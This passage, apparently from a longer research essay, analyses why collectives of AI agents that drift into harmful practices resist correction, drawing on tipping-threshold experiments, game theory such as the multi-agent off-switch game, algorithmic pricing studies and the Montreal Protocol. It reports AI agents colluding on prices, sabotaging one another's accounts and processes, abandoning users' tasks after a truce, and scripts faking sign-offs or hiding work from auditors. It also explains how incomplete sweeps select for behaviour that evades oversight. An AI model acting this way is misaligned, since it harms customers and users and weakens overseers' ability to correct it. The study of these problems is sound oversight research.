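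The confederates also differed from the firms in the coordination game because they kept using the new name however often it failed. A quarter of the group may be enough to change a convention if they will accept losses until the others switch. Ordinary members who count their earnings after each round would need a larger group or someone to compensate them.

### Thresholds among language models

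In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming experiment with AI agents. In most runs, 24 copies of one language model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, so the agents had no reason to aim for general agreement.

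With three of the four models, the whole population was still using one letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth model took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed. Once a convention had formed, the agents kept to it for as long as the researchers watched.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. When copies of one model could choose only Q or M, their first choices were split almost evenly. After the first encounter, agents that had matched their partner repeated their letter 99 percent of the time, and agents that had failed to match switched 97 percent of the time. A bias appeared by the third encounter. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85 percent of the time, but agents that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many encounters, this difference led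 most populations to settle on M. A developer who tested only copies with no history of encounters would have missed the bias.

The researchers then added committed agents who always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent for Meta's Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent for Meta's Llama 2. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers gave the Llama 3 agents a shorter memory and a larger population. Even without committed agents, those running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two conventions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are poor guides to current systems. The width of the range is more informative, since nothing comparable appeared among the human groups.

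*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) has since mapped these thresholds for four small open-weight models. The researchers tested conventions made of emotion words, colours, shapes and letters. Within each set, they measured how large a committed group had to be to replace each convention with each of the others. For large populations they used a mathematical approximation, which they checked against simulations.

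The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on which convention was in place and which one those agents promoted. In populations running on a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 percent could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. For another pair of words, the thresholds were closer, at 21 percent in one direction and 29 percent in the other. With a third pair, the population moved from the first word to the second by itself, and no committed group, however large, could bring it back. For some pairs, populations running on a Llama model gave up the established word under the smallest pressure but never settled on the new one. The strength of each convention also varied from model to model.

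The threshold also depended on population size. In small groups it could vary considerably between runs, because a few chance encounters shaped what everyone remembered. As a group grew, its threshold rose or fell, depending on the pair, and then levelled off. An overseer who tests a correction on a dozen agents may therefore get the wrong threshold for a thousand.

These asymmetries affect how hard a collective is to correct. If the intended behaviour were the weak convention in the DeepSeek pair with thresholds of 3 and 63 percent, and the collective had drifted to the strong one, the overseer would have to convert nearly two thirds of the agents. The correction would collapse if 3 percent of them later stuck firmly to the old habit. If the intended behaviour were the strong convention instead, the same collective would be easy to correct and hard to corrupt. No word earned a higher reward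 than any other, so the advantage came entirely from how the model responds to its recent history, which may not favour the behaviour people want.

Flint and colleagues note that real conventions often differ in value, that real populations mix models, and that their members don't meet at random. A large difference in payoff might outweigh the small asymmetries they found, or agents with longer instructions might ignore what their partners did. Nobody has yet measured a threshold for agents doing ordinary work, such as reviewing code.

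### Agreement that isn't a convention

Agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Different agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

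An overseer has to tell this kind of agreement from a convention because the remedy differs. If agents skip a check because their partners skip it, changing enough of them will cause the others to change too. If each agent would skip it anyway, changing 43 percent of them leaves the other 57 percent as they were. The overseer can find out which is true by testing a fresh copy that hasn't seen the group's past decisions. If the copy skips the check, it has a disposition that the developer needs to train away. If it performs the check at first and stops only after it interacts with the group, it is following a convention.

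Shared dispositions can also help correction. If copies of a model respond alike to a new fact, a fact that persuades one copy may persuade them all, and the threshold would then not prevent the change.

Anthropic tested how well groups use such a fact. In its "hidden profile" test, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which person to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. For the group to choose correctly, an agent with a decisive fact had to recognise its importance and mention it, and the others had to give it more weight than their apparent consensus.

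Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, while one coin toss for the whole group would have been right 50 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents were capable of the judgement, but discussion led most groups to choose the option that their common knowledge supported.

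The consensus here rests on beliefs, not on a reward for matching, so it is a different obstacle from the threshold of 3/7, and a collective could face both. Before 43 firms can move together, they have to agree that the current practice has drifted, and the only person with the evidence may be one engineer who has read the code. The success rates don't separate agents that kept quiet from agents that spoke up and weren't believed, and each episode was a single discussion with no established habit to overcome. Anthropic found that more capable models did better, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that this obstacle may shrink, but the reward for matching would remain even if every agent knew all the facts.

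### What people would pay to leave together

Social media use is an everyday practice that has been studied with real money at stake. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A randomly drawn offer would later decide whether a student got the deal, so students who asked for more than they needed risked missing a payment they would have accepted. More than 1,000 students took part across the experiments.

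The researchers first asked what students would want for leaving alone. They then asked what they would want if all the other participants at their university had also received an offer to leave. In the last step, everyone who took part would leave together, including the student who was answering. These were the average answers of people who already used each platform:

| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
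|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving after others have received an offer to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The same students thus wanted to be paid to leave on their own, but would have paid for everyone to leave together. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence among the participating students. Someone who looked only at the first row, or at the hours spent on the platforms, would conclude that the users are content. An overseer who asks members of a drifted collective one at a time whether they want to give up a practice could make the same mistake.

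Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that users' main reason for staying was fear of missing out. Among users who wished their network would leave, 40 percent of those on TikTok and 76 percent of those on Instagram gave it as their primary reason. That fear makes the trap harder to escape than the one in the coordination game, where a firm that moved alone lost only what it had gained from matching. Each additional user makes life worse for people outside the platform, so a student who leaves ends up worse off than if the platform had never existed. In the researchers' model, this harm is the difference between the first and last rows, which is $79 for the average TikTok user.

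To check whether students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map applications. Users would have needed to be paid to give up the apps even if everyone else gave them up too, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. The method therefore doesn't explain the result for social platforms.

This finding may not apply to all users. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study. The collective departure was also partly hypothetical, because it would happen only if two thirds of the students at a university joined. Instagram respondents put the chance of that at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's presence even less, which suggests that doubts about the plan didn't create the effect.

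The middle row of the table shows a problem for anyone organising a departure. Even after others had received an offer to leave, about 70 percent of users still wanted to be paid to leave too. They may have expected many of the others to stay, or they may have had friends elsewhere. But if most people would still prefer to be on the platform after a partial exodus, students who left together could return once the four weeks were over. The departure would last only if it were large enough that people no longer wanted to go back, and the experiment doesn't establish how large that is.

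### Where a convention gives way

The mechanism depends on large losses from mismatches. If a firm that follows the better practice earns 2 instead of nothing when it meets one that doesn't, the threshold in the coordination game falls from 3/7 to 1/5. If it earns 3 or more, the threshold disappears and each firm can switch at any time. An overseer can therefore reduce the losses from mismatches instead of trying to change the members. In the sign-off case, software that lets a weekly release work alongside a daily one would allow careful firms to switch first and still work with the others.

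A threshold can also be low because members respond to their neighbours rather than to the whole population. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents on a grid or a network, each of which adopts whatever practice has been more common around it. A committed minority moves by swapping places with neighbours. In many of the arrangements, the minority's practice eventually spread to everybody, and the main difference was how long this took. More movement shortened the time considerably.

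An agent with four neighbours follows once three of them have changed, however large the population is. A few dozen committed agents can therefore convert one neighbourhood after another without ever approaching 43 percent of the total. The simulated agents have no payoffs and the committed ones stay committed indefinitely, so Shymanski and colleagues present the simulation as a study of the mechanism, not a forecast for any real collective. It does suggest that an overseer with limited means should concentrate on one cluster of closely connected firms before moving to the next, because the same effort spread thinly across an industry might fail everywhere.

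Sweden shows what an authority can do when no such gradual route exists. Drivers can't switch sides of the road one neighbourhood at a time, and a driver who switches first risks a head-on collision. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* reports that 83 percent of voters in a 1955 referendum wanted to keep driving on the left. By then the neighbouring countries drove on the right, cross-border traffic was growing fast, and accidents involving foreign cars in Sweden or Swedish cars abroad were growing even faster. In 1963 Parliament voted by almost six to one to switch to the right.

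The government gave itself more than four years to prepare. Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs, many of which stayed covered until the day of the change, and the government paid for new or rebuilt buses with doors on the other side. Road crews painted the new markings in white, and drivers were to follow the old yellow ones until the change. Experiments had indicated that practising beforehand would do more harm than good, because people who switched to the right and back made more mistakes than people who had never switched. The whole country moved to the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, with traffic stopped for five hours in most places and for up to 28 in Stockholm.

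The new convention held. The average driver lapsed into driving on the left at least once, but everyone else was now on the right, so a lapse was dangerous and nobody had a reason to repeat it. During the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average. Lower speed limits may explain some of this. Nearly two months after the change, 57 percent of people were in favour of it and 20 percent against. Baldwin suggests some supporters may merely have accepted the inevitable.

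To switch to driving on the right, Sweden paid more than 600 million kronor, or about 5 percent of what the country spent on motor transport in a year. Officials had estimated the cost at 16 million for a change in 1943 and 215 million for one in 1959, when far more vehicles and roads depended on the old rule. The state covered nearly all of the actual cost with a temporary tax on vehicles, so nobody had to bear a large loss for the others. Once Parliament had decided, the convention itself was very little obstacle, and most of the money went on buses and roads.

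Authority alone isn't enough, though. The Manchu government of China began trying to abolish footbinding, the painful reshaping of girls' feet, in 1665. As Ye and Zino recount, families continued because a daughter with unbound feet had poorer marriage prospects, and at the beginning of the twentieth century most women in northern rural counties still had bound feet. Once it began to decline, the practice ended within about 30 years. The Swedish government could set a morning when all drivers would see each other switch, but an imperial ban gave a family no assurance that its neighbours would comply.

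A developer that runs every agent in a collective is in the same position as Sweden, because it can update them all at once. If the agents belong to several hundred firms and come from different developers, someone would need to set a common date and show each firm that the others have kept to it.

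## Competition that penalises whoever corrects first

Competition can be harder to correct than a convention. Sweden could switch the side of the road it drove on in a single morning because every driver wanted to be on the same side as the others. But if firms gain from a practice they have drifted into regardless of how many competitors have given it up, persuading some to stop won't make the rest want to.

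Suppose the firms in the sign-off example can now combine their code without trouble, whatever their release schedules, but compete for customers. Each would earn 10 a month if reading took no time and the code had no faults. Reading every change costs a firm 1 in engineers' time. A firm that reads while the others skip also loses 3 in business to its faster competitors, and a firm that skips while the others read gains 3 from them. Unread code causes faults in the software that everyone runs, which cost each firm 5 if all firms skip and proportionately less if fewer do. With several hundred firms, one firm's own choice hardly changes that figure, so its monthly earnings are roughly these:

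| | All the others skip | All the others read |
|---|---|---|
| The firm skips | 5 | 13 |
| The firm reads | 1 | 9 |

Each firm would earn 9 instead of 5 if they all went back to reading. But a firm earns 4 more by skipping, whether the others read or skip, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If an overseer persuades 99 firms in 100 to read again, the one still skipping earns about 13, and each of the 99 would gain by copying it. This game has no equivalent of the 3/7 threshold in the coordination game, past which firms kept one another on the better practice. The correction therefore lasts only as long as something outweighs the gain of 4 from skipping.

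### A process that outlasts its participants

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. In his production web scenario, competitive pressure to produce is the control loop that keeps the process on course.

An overseer who corrected the software firms one at a time would fail because of the same loop. Say a firm with 1 percent of the market starts reading every change again and loses a tenth of its remaining customers each quarter. It has 66 percent of them left after a year and 28 percent after three years. The share of the market served by carefully read code therefore rises from zero to 1 percent, then falls to about 0.3 percent. If the overseer closes a firm that skips the reading, its customers move to other firms that skip it. Better-aligned AI agents wouldn't change the table, since a firm's managers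 would still have to choose between earning 5 and earning 1.

Critch also describes a loop outside markets. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other people watch the screens and give the order, under public instructions to retaliate. A malfunction starts the war in both versions, because each country deters the other by threatening to retaliate. The sign-off rule was meant to put a person back into the process, but that achieves little here if the person has instructions to retaliate.

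An overseer can try to change what the agents want or reduce the pressure on them. Critch thinks both are valuable and probably necessary. In the table, the first would mean firms that care about the faults they cause for others, and the second would mean shrinking the 4. He concedes that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in any given industry. He also points out that some of these processes do good, and that there have been races to the top as well as to the bottom. If customers paid extra for code that a person had read, competition would spread the practice of reading code as effectively as it now spreads the practice of skipping it.

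### Two agents that would each wait if they were alone

Critch's evidence consists of stories, which can't establish when agents that accept correction individually stop accepting it as a group. We can at least state the conditions using game theory. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to several agents.

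In the original game, an AI agent is considering an action without knowing its value to people, u. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person's approval. Acting is worth u and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person sees u and approves the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

Here β measures how unreliable the person's judgement is. When β is close to 0, the person approves every good action and stops every bad one. The person approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and about 52 percent when β is 10.

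Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

For a given u, waiting is worth −u / (1 + e^(u/β)) more than acting. This difference is positive when the action is harmful, because the person may stop it, and negative when the action is good, because the person may wrongly refuse it. These gains and losses balance on average when μ equals σ²/(2β). Above that limit the agent is confident enough to act without asking, and below −σ²/(2β) it switches itself off. With σ² and β both at 1, the limit is 0.5. Doubling β halves the limit to 0.25, while doubling σ² instead raises it to 1. The agent therefore defers when it is unsure whether the action is good and trusts the person's judgment.

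Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can respond immediately or wait for its government. These are the payoffs to one system, depending on what the other does:

| | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the other system is off, waiting earns 5 and acting earns 4, so each system would defer if it were alone. If both wait, the governments can coordinate and each side gets 6. But suppose one system expects the other to act with probability q. Acting is then worth 3q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − q, and waiting is worth 2q + 6(1 − q), or 6 − 4q. Acting is better when

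4 − q > 6 − 4q, which means q > 2/3

Two systems that each expect the other to act will both act and get 3, although any goal either has would be better served if both waited. If one country then corrects its system so that it waits again, that system drops from 3 to 2 while the other rises from 3 to 4. This penalty for correcting first is milder than the one in the sign-off table, because once both systems wait, neither gains by going back to acting. For waiting to be the better choice, each system only has to believe that the probability of the other waiting is above one third.

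Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a Nash equilibrium for all agents to wait, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its choice alone. Second, in every equilibrium where agents choose without randomising, waiting must be at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off. The two countries fail the second condition because it is also an equilibrium for both to act. The standard is strict, because a group fails if a bad equilibrium exists, however unlikely the agents are to reach it.

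Their proofs concern a different game, in which everybody receives the same payoff and the agents differ only in their beliefs. If the value of the actions together is the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that would defer alone also defer as a group. This result can fail when the actions interact. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, and σ² and β are 1. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 defers when it is alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it knows the other agent will act, it expects its own action to add 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts without asking.

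Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive case is a knife edge. This is mathematically correct, but a small interaction has a small effect here. Only agents whose expected value lies between 0.35 and 0.5 switch from waiting to acting. The proofs also don't depend on rivalry, since the agents share every gain and loss. The two-country example does depend on rivalry, but its numbers are illustrative and don't follow from the theorems.

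The analysis of interacting actions covers only two agents, which choose once and simultaneously. The agents' beliefs are fixed, and each knows what the other believes. Agents that could talk, or learn from earlier crises, might do better or worse. In an earlier model, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), designers can induce deference in some cases by giving agents suitable beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. One developer could do that for all its own agents, but two rival countries each control only one system and can't set what the other's system believes.

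### Pricing programs that return to high prices

Pricing software is the closest thing to a direct test, because researchers have pushed one of a pair of drifted programs back towards the behaviour that customers would want and observed the result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple programs set prices in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the program keeps a table of its estimates of the long-run profit from each of 15 possible prices, for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the previous period. The program tries prices at random at first, then relies increasingly on the table.

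The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. In the main experiment of 1,000 runs, their profits settled on average 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. Each program pursued its own profit, and the pair had no collective goal or procedure for choosing one.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and let it return to its learned strategy. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. Prices recovered in a similar way after the researchers held one price down for five periods. The single-period cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.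 It typically reduced the profits of the program forced to make it by 3 to 4 percent over the whole episode, with later profits counting for less.

Calvano and colleagues interpret the response as punishment. In their view, each program has learned that undercutting starts a price war, so neither undercuts. After small forced cuts, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which they argue wouldn't happen if the system were simply returning to its stable prices.

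That reading is now in serious doubt. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in nearly the same market, froze their tables, and found the same recovery after a forced cut in 98 percent of pairs. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price just as it had after an undercut, and the pair then returned to its earlier prices. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same resting point. A direct test also showed that the threat of punishment did not deter most of the programs. Facing an opponent that would cooperate until undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77 percent undercut it within four periods.

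Part of the return to earlier prices came from the set-up itself. When two frozen tables set prices based only on the previous prices, the prices must eventually repeat. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned 70 percent of the time, in 14 periods on average. Training raised that rate to 99 percent, shortened the return to about five periods, and made prices settle at a high level. A frozen table can also make prices fall further before they recover, so the further drop after a small cut doesn't prove punishment.

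An overseer needs a different remedy depending on which account is correct. If the programs punish price cuts, a seller that corrects first loses money, so the overseer has to move the sellers together or compensate the first. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a single forced cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But they also calculated the best long-run plan against each partner with its strategy held fixed, and it would have raised profits by an average of 17.5 percent. Prices stayed high because neither program ever tried such a plan. On that account, the pair shows the simplest kind of structural resistance, a pull back to a resting point, and a seller with a good enough long-run plan could leave that point with little real penalty.

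Changing partners was a much stronger correction than changing prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs from different pairs, average prices fell from about 67 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 percent. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired programs that were still learning. Profits first fell from 85 percent of the possible gain to about 20 percent. The new pairs then learned to charge high prices again in less than a tenth of the original training time, although they ended somewhat lower. The high prices depended on the particular pair, but programs could relearn them with new partners, so an overseer would have to keep reshuffling the programs or stop them from learning.

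#### How far the set-up resembles a market

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If a period lasted a few minutes, that would take years, during which costs, products and competitors would change. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that faster learning is possible without building economic knowledge into the programs. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing software, and cites work in which Q-learning programs that kept experimenting enough didn't sustain high prices.

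The choice of 15 prices may also matter. With 100 possible prices, Calvano and colleagues still found profits 70 percent of the way to the monopoly level, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices only 24 percent of the way to it. The two figures measure different things, and the second team stopped training after a fixed time. Even so, a result that depends this much on training time and the number of prices is weak evidence about any real industry.

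### Language models as sellers

Slow learning is not a problem for language models because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of market with instructions to maximise long-term profit, and pairs of them quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. According to an August 2026 version of the paper, this also holds with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the original experiments. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions repeated the aim of long-term profit than when they mentioned selling more by charging less.

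To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the replacement. Concern about a rival's response was therefore one cause of the high prices, much as expecting the other system to act leads the two countries astray. The agents also tended to answer low prices with low prices for several periods, though the effect faded over time. This pattern comes from a statistical analysis of ordinary play, so it is weaker evidence that high prices return after a correction than a forced price cut would provide.

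Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The number of sellers is notable because economists expect collusion to get harder as sellers are added. But Anthropic doesn't report forcing any agent to lower its price, so the experiment shows that agents can reach high prices together, but not whether they would return to them after a forced cut.

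Language models don't always keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Most older learning programs end up pricing near cost in this market, though some take millions of periods to do so. Language models that chose a new price every period and saw the full record of their rival's prices could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits and set a price plan for many periods at a time moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another.

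An overseer might therefore correct a market by changing what the agents see, without retraining any of them. But changing this for only one seller may not be enough. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two arrangements, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to price just below it, and both stayed above cost. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies in this field use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real sellers differ in their costs, models and information, and nobody has shown whether a mixed group of language models would return to high prices after a regulator pushed them down.

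### When correcting first stops being a disadvantage

In the sign-off table, a firm gains 4 by skipping the reading, and 3 of that comes from customers who prefer faster releases. If customers stopped caring about speed, the firm would gain only the 1 it saves in engineers' time, and a subsidy or fine of slightly more than 1 would bring reading back. Part of Christiano's objection to the production web was that real penalties are often this small.

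The number of competitors also matters, because a firm in a smaller market bears a larger share of the harm it causes. If n equal firms share the code, each loses 5/n when any one of them skips. If a firm gains only 1 by skipping, it would read voluntarily in a market of four, where its own skipping would lose it 1.25, but would skip in a market of ten, where it would lose only 0.5. If the gain is 4, though, both firms would skip even in a market of two, since each would lose only 2.5 through its own skipping.

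But a small number of competitors can also help a harmful practice last. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. When a seller kept entering and leaving at random, the gain dropped below 60 percent and sellers responded only mildly to price cuts. A regulator might prefer a few large firms to get careful code but many firms to get low prices.

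Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can make their cooperation conditional. Suppose all the firms read, and each will go back to skipping if it finds out that another has skipped. A firm that secretly skips earns 13 instead of 9 until the others find out, and 5 instead of 9 from then on. If it values each month's earnings 5 percent less than those of the month before, skipping doesn't pay as long as the others find out within about 13 months. In the original example they might never find out, because a script can fill in the sign-off field. The threat is also crude, because one careless firm among several hundred would end careful reading everywhere.

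AI agents have had mixed results at this sort of cooperation. When Anthropic let agents communicate while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents did better in a test where three copies of one model had orders to convert the same program into three different languages. The copies first treated one another as saboteurs, disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill competing processes, but with Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

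But a truce between agents isn't always a correction. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. The agents that fixed minimum prices over a private channel were also keeping an agreement. Agents' ability to make agreements helps an overseer only if the overseer has some influence over what they agree on.

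### The Montreal Protocol's rules for outsiders

When the first country to correct a problem would lose out to competitors, governments have responded by penalising countries that don't correct it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, is a treaty to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every country gains when others stop using CFCs, but a country that stops alone has to pay for substitutes, and its producers can lose customers to competitors abroad.

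Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 amended rules also banned exports to them. Later bans covered listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

A small model shows what such rules can do. Let a country earn 5 from trade in the goods concerned if it can trade with everyone, and let switching to substitutes cost it 1. Its own effect on the ozone layer is too small to influence its choice. Without the trade rules, it earns 4 if it joins and 5 if it stays out, so it stays out however many others join. With the rules, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If a share s of its trading partners has joined, the country earns 5s − 1 inside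 the treaty and 5(1 − s) outside. It gains by joining when

5s − 1 > 5(1 − s), which means s > 0.6

The rules have turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a convention. A country that joins still loses by it below 60 percent, but above that level outsiders want to join and members want to stay. The treaty also protected the first to join, because it could take effect only once at least 11 countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. With the invented figures above, members would be past the threshold from the first day.

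The treaty took effect in 1989, and by 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified it. The trade rules were one reason among several. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had alarmed the public. The US government estimated that the country would gain from cutting its use even if no other country did, so it faced little penalty for going first. Developing countries got an extra ten years, and from the early 1990s a fund helped pay their costs. The case shows that governments can remove the disadvantage of correcting first when they can agree on a rule and enforce it at their borders, but not how well the trade rules would have worked without the substitutes and the money.

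The rules also did not work against cheating inside a member country. Emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, began to rise again after about 2012, although members were reporting almost no production. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements of the air, which no producer could falsify, and emissions fell once the finding became public.

Software firms could copy the treaty by refusing code from any firm whose engineers don't read its code. But code that an engineer has read looks the same as code that nobody has read, so the firms would have to inspect one another's work as it happened. The treaty's members had a similar problem. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether a factory used CFCs to clean a circuit board that no longer contains any. Under the treaty, members also had to consider banning such products, and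 in 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible.

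## Selection in favour of behaviour that survives correction

An inspection that catches some offences more easily than others changes which offences remain. Suppose, in the sign-off case, that agents at many firms use scripts to fill in the approval field. Most of the scripts fill it in within a second, but a few wait several minutes because an engineer once added a delay for a slow server. An auditor who searches for instant approvals will remove most of the fast scripts and miss many of the slow ones. If the firms then copy whatever still works, the slow scripts will spread, although nobody wrote them to fool an auditor.

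### How three sweeps make a rare habit common

Imagine 100,000 agents with some unwanted habit. In 1 percent of them the habit takes a persistent form that is harder to find or remove. An overseer makes repeated sweeps, each of which removes half of the persistent agents and 90 percent of the ordinary ones:

| | Persistent | Ordinary | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
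| After one sweep | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |
| After two sweeps | 250 | 990 | 20% |
| After three sweeps | 125 | 99 | 56% |

A persistent agent is five times as likely as an ordinary one to survive a sweep, so each sweep multiplies the ratio of persistent to ordinary agents by five. But only 224 agents are left after three sweeps, about 0.2 percent of the original number. If the survivors never reproduce, the overseer has almost finished, and it hardly matters that most of them are persistent.

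If the survivors multiply until there are 100,000 again, in the same proportions, the next sweep removes only 68 percent of them, whereas the first removed 90 percent.

Agents may also multiply between sweeps. The ordinary form has to grow tenfold between sweeps to make up its losses, while the persistent form only has to double. Suppose both grow fourfold. Over three rounds, the persistent agents increase from 1,000 to 8,000, but the sweeps appear to be working because the total falls from 100,000 to about 14,000. The persistent agents keep doubling each round, so the total passes 100,000 again in the seventh. Sweeping more than twice as often would shrink both forms.

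Persistent agents may also leave fewer copies than ordinary ones. If they leave 10 percent fewer in each round of copying, 16 rounds without a sweep cancel the advantage that one sweep gave them. At 1 percent fewer, this takes 160 rounds. If they leave just as many copies as ordinary agents, their share never falls, however long the overseer waits.

### Whether selection still counts as drift without a goal

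Selected behaviour often looks designed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the next host. The fluke does not plan this. Flukes that had this effect on ants left more offspring, so the trait spread. A population of scripts can likewise become good at passing audits even though neither the scripts nor the population aims to. This is still drift, because the change is cumulative and nobody chose it as a whole, and the collective still has no goal.

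The lack of a goal is less reassuring when selection is at work. A ball rolling down a valley stops at a new barrier, but a varied population can get past one without devising anything if one of its members already behaves in a way that survives correction. The overseer then removes that member's competitors by correcting them. However, selection can only act on variants that exist, while an agent that plans can think of a response that nobody has tried.

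Some agents may survive because they deliberately resist correction, for example by hiding their work from auditors so that they can finish their tasks. Sweeps make such agents more common for the same reason that they make the slow scripts more common. The sceptic may be right that few members of a drifted collective would defend it at first, but repeated, incomplete correction could increase the proportion who would.

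### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks applied this reasoning to AI in March 2023. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems appear to meet all three. Users adapt them to different tasks, developers build new versions on old ones, and people adopt some systems more widely than others. Selection doesn't require reproduction, because imitation is enough to pass traits on.

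Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes and makes no mention of genes:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + change made by copying

Here z is the trait, w is the number of agents that each agent leaves behind, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more behind. It would be zero if all agents had the same amount of the trait or left the same number behind. Suppose z is 1 for a persistent agent and 0 for an ordinary one. In the first sweep above, the covariance is 0.00396 and w̄ is 0.104, so the average of z rises by 0.038, which takes the persistent share from 1 percent to 4.8 percent. The last term is zero if copies are faithful, but it would cancel what the covariance adds if copies did not resemble their originals.

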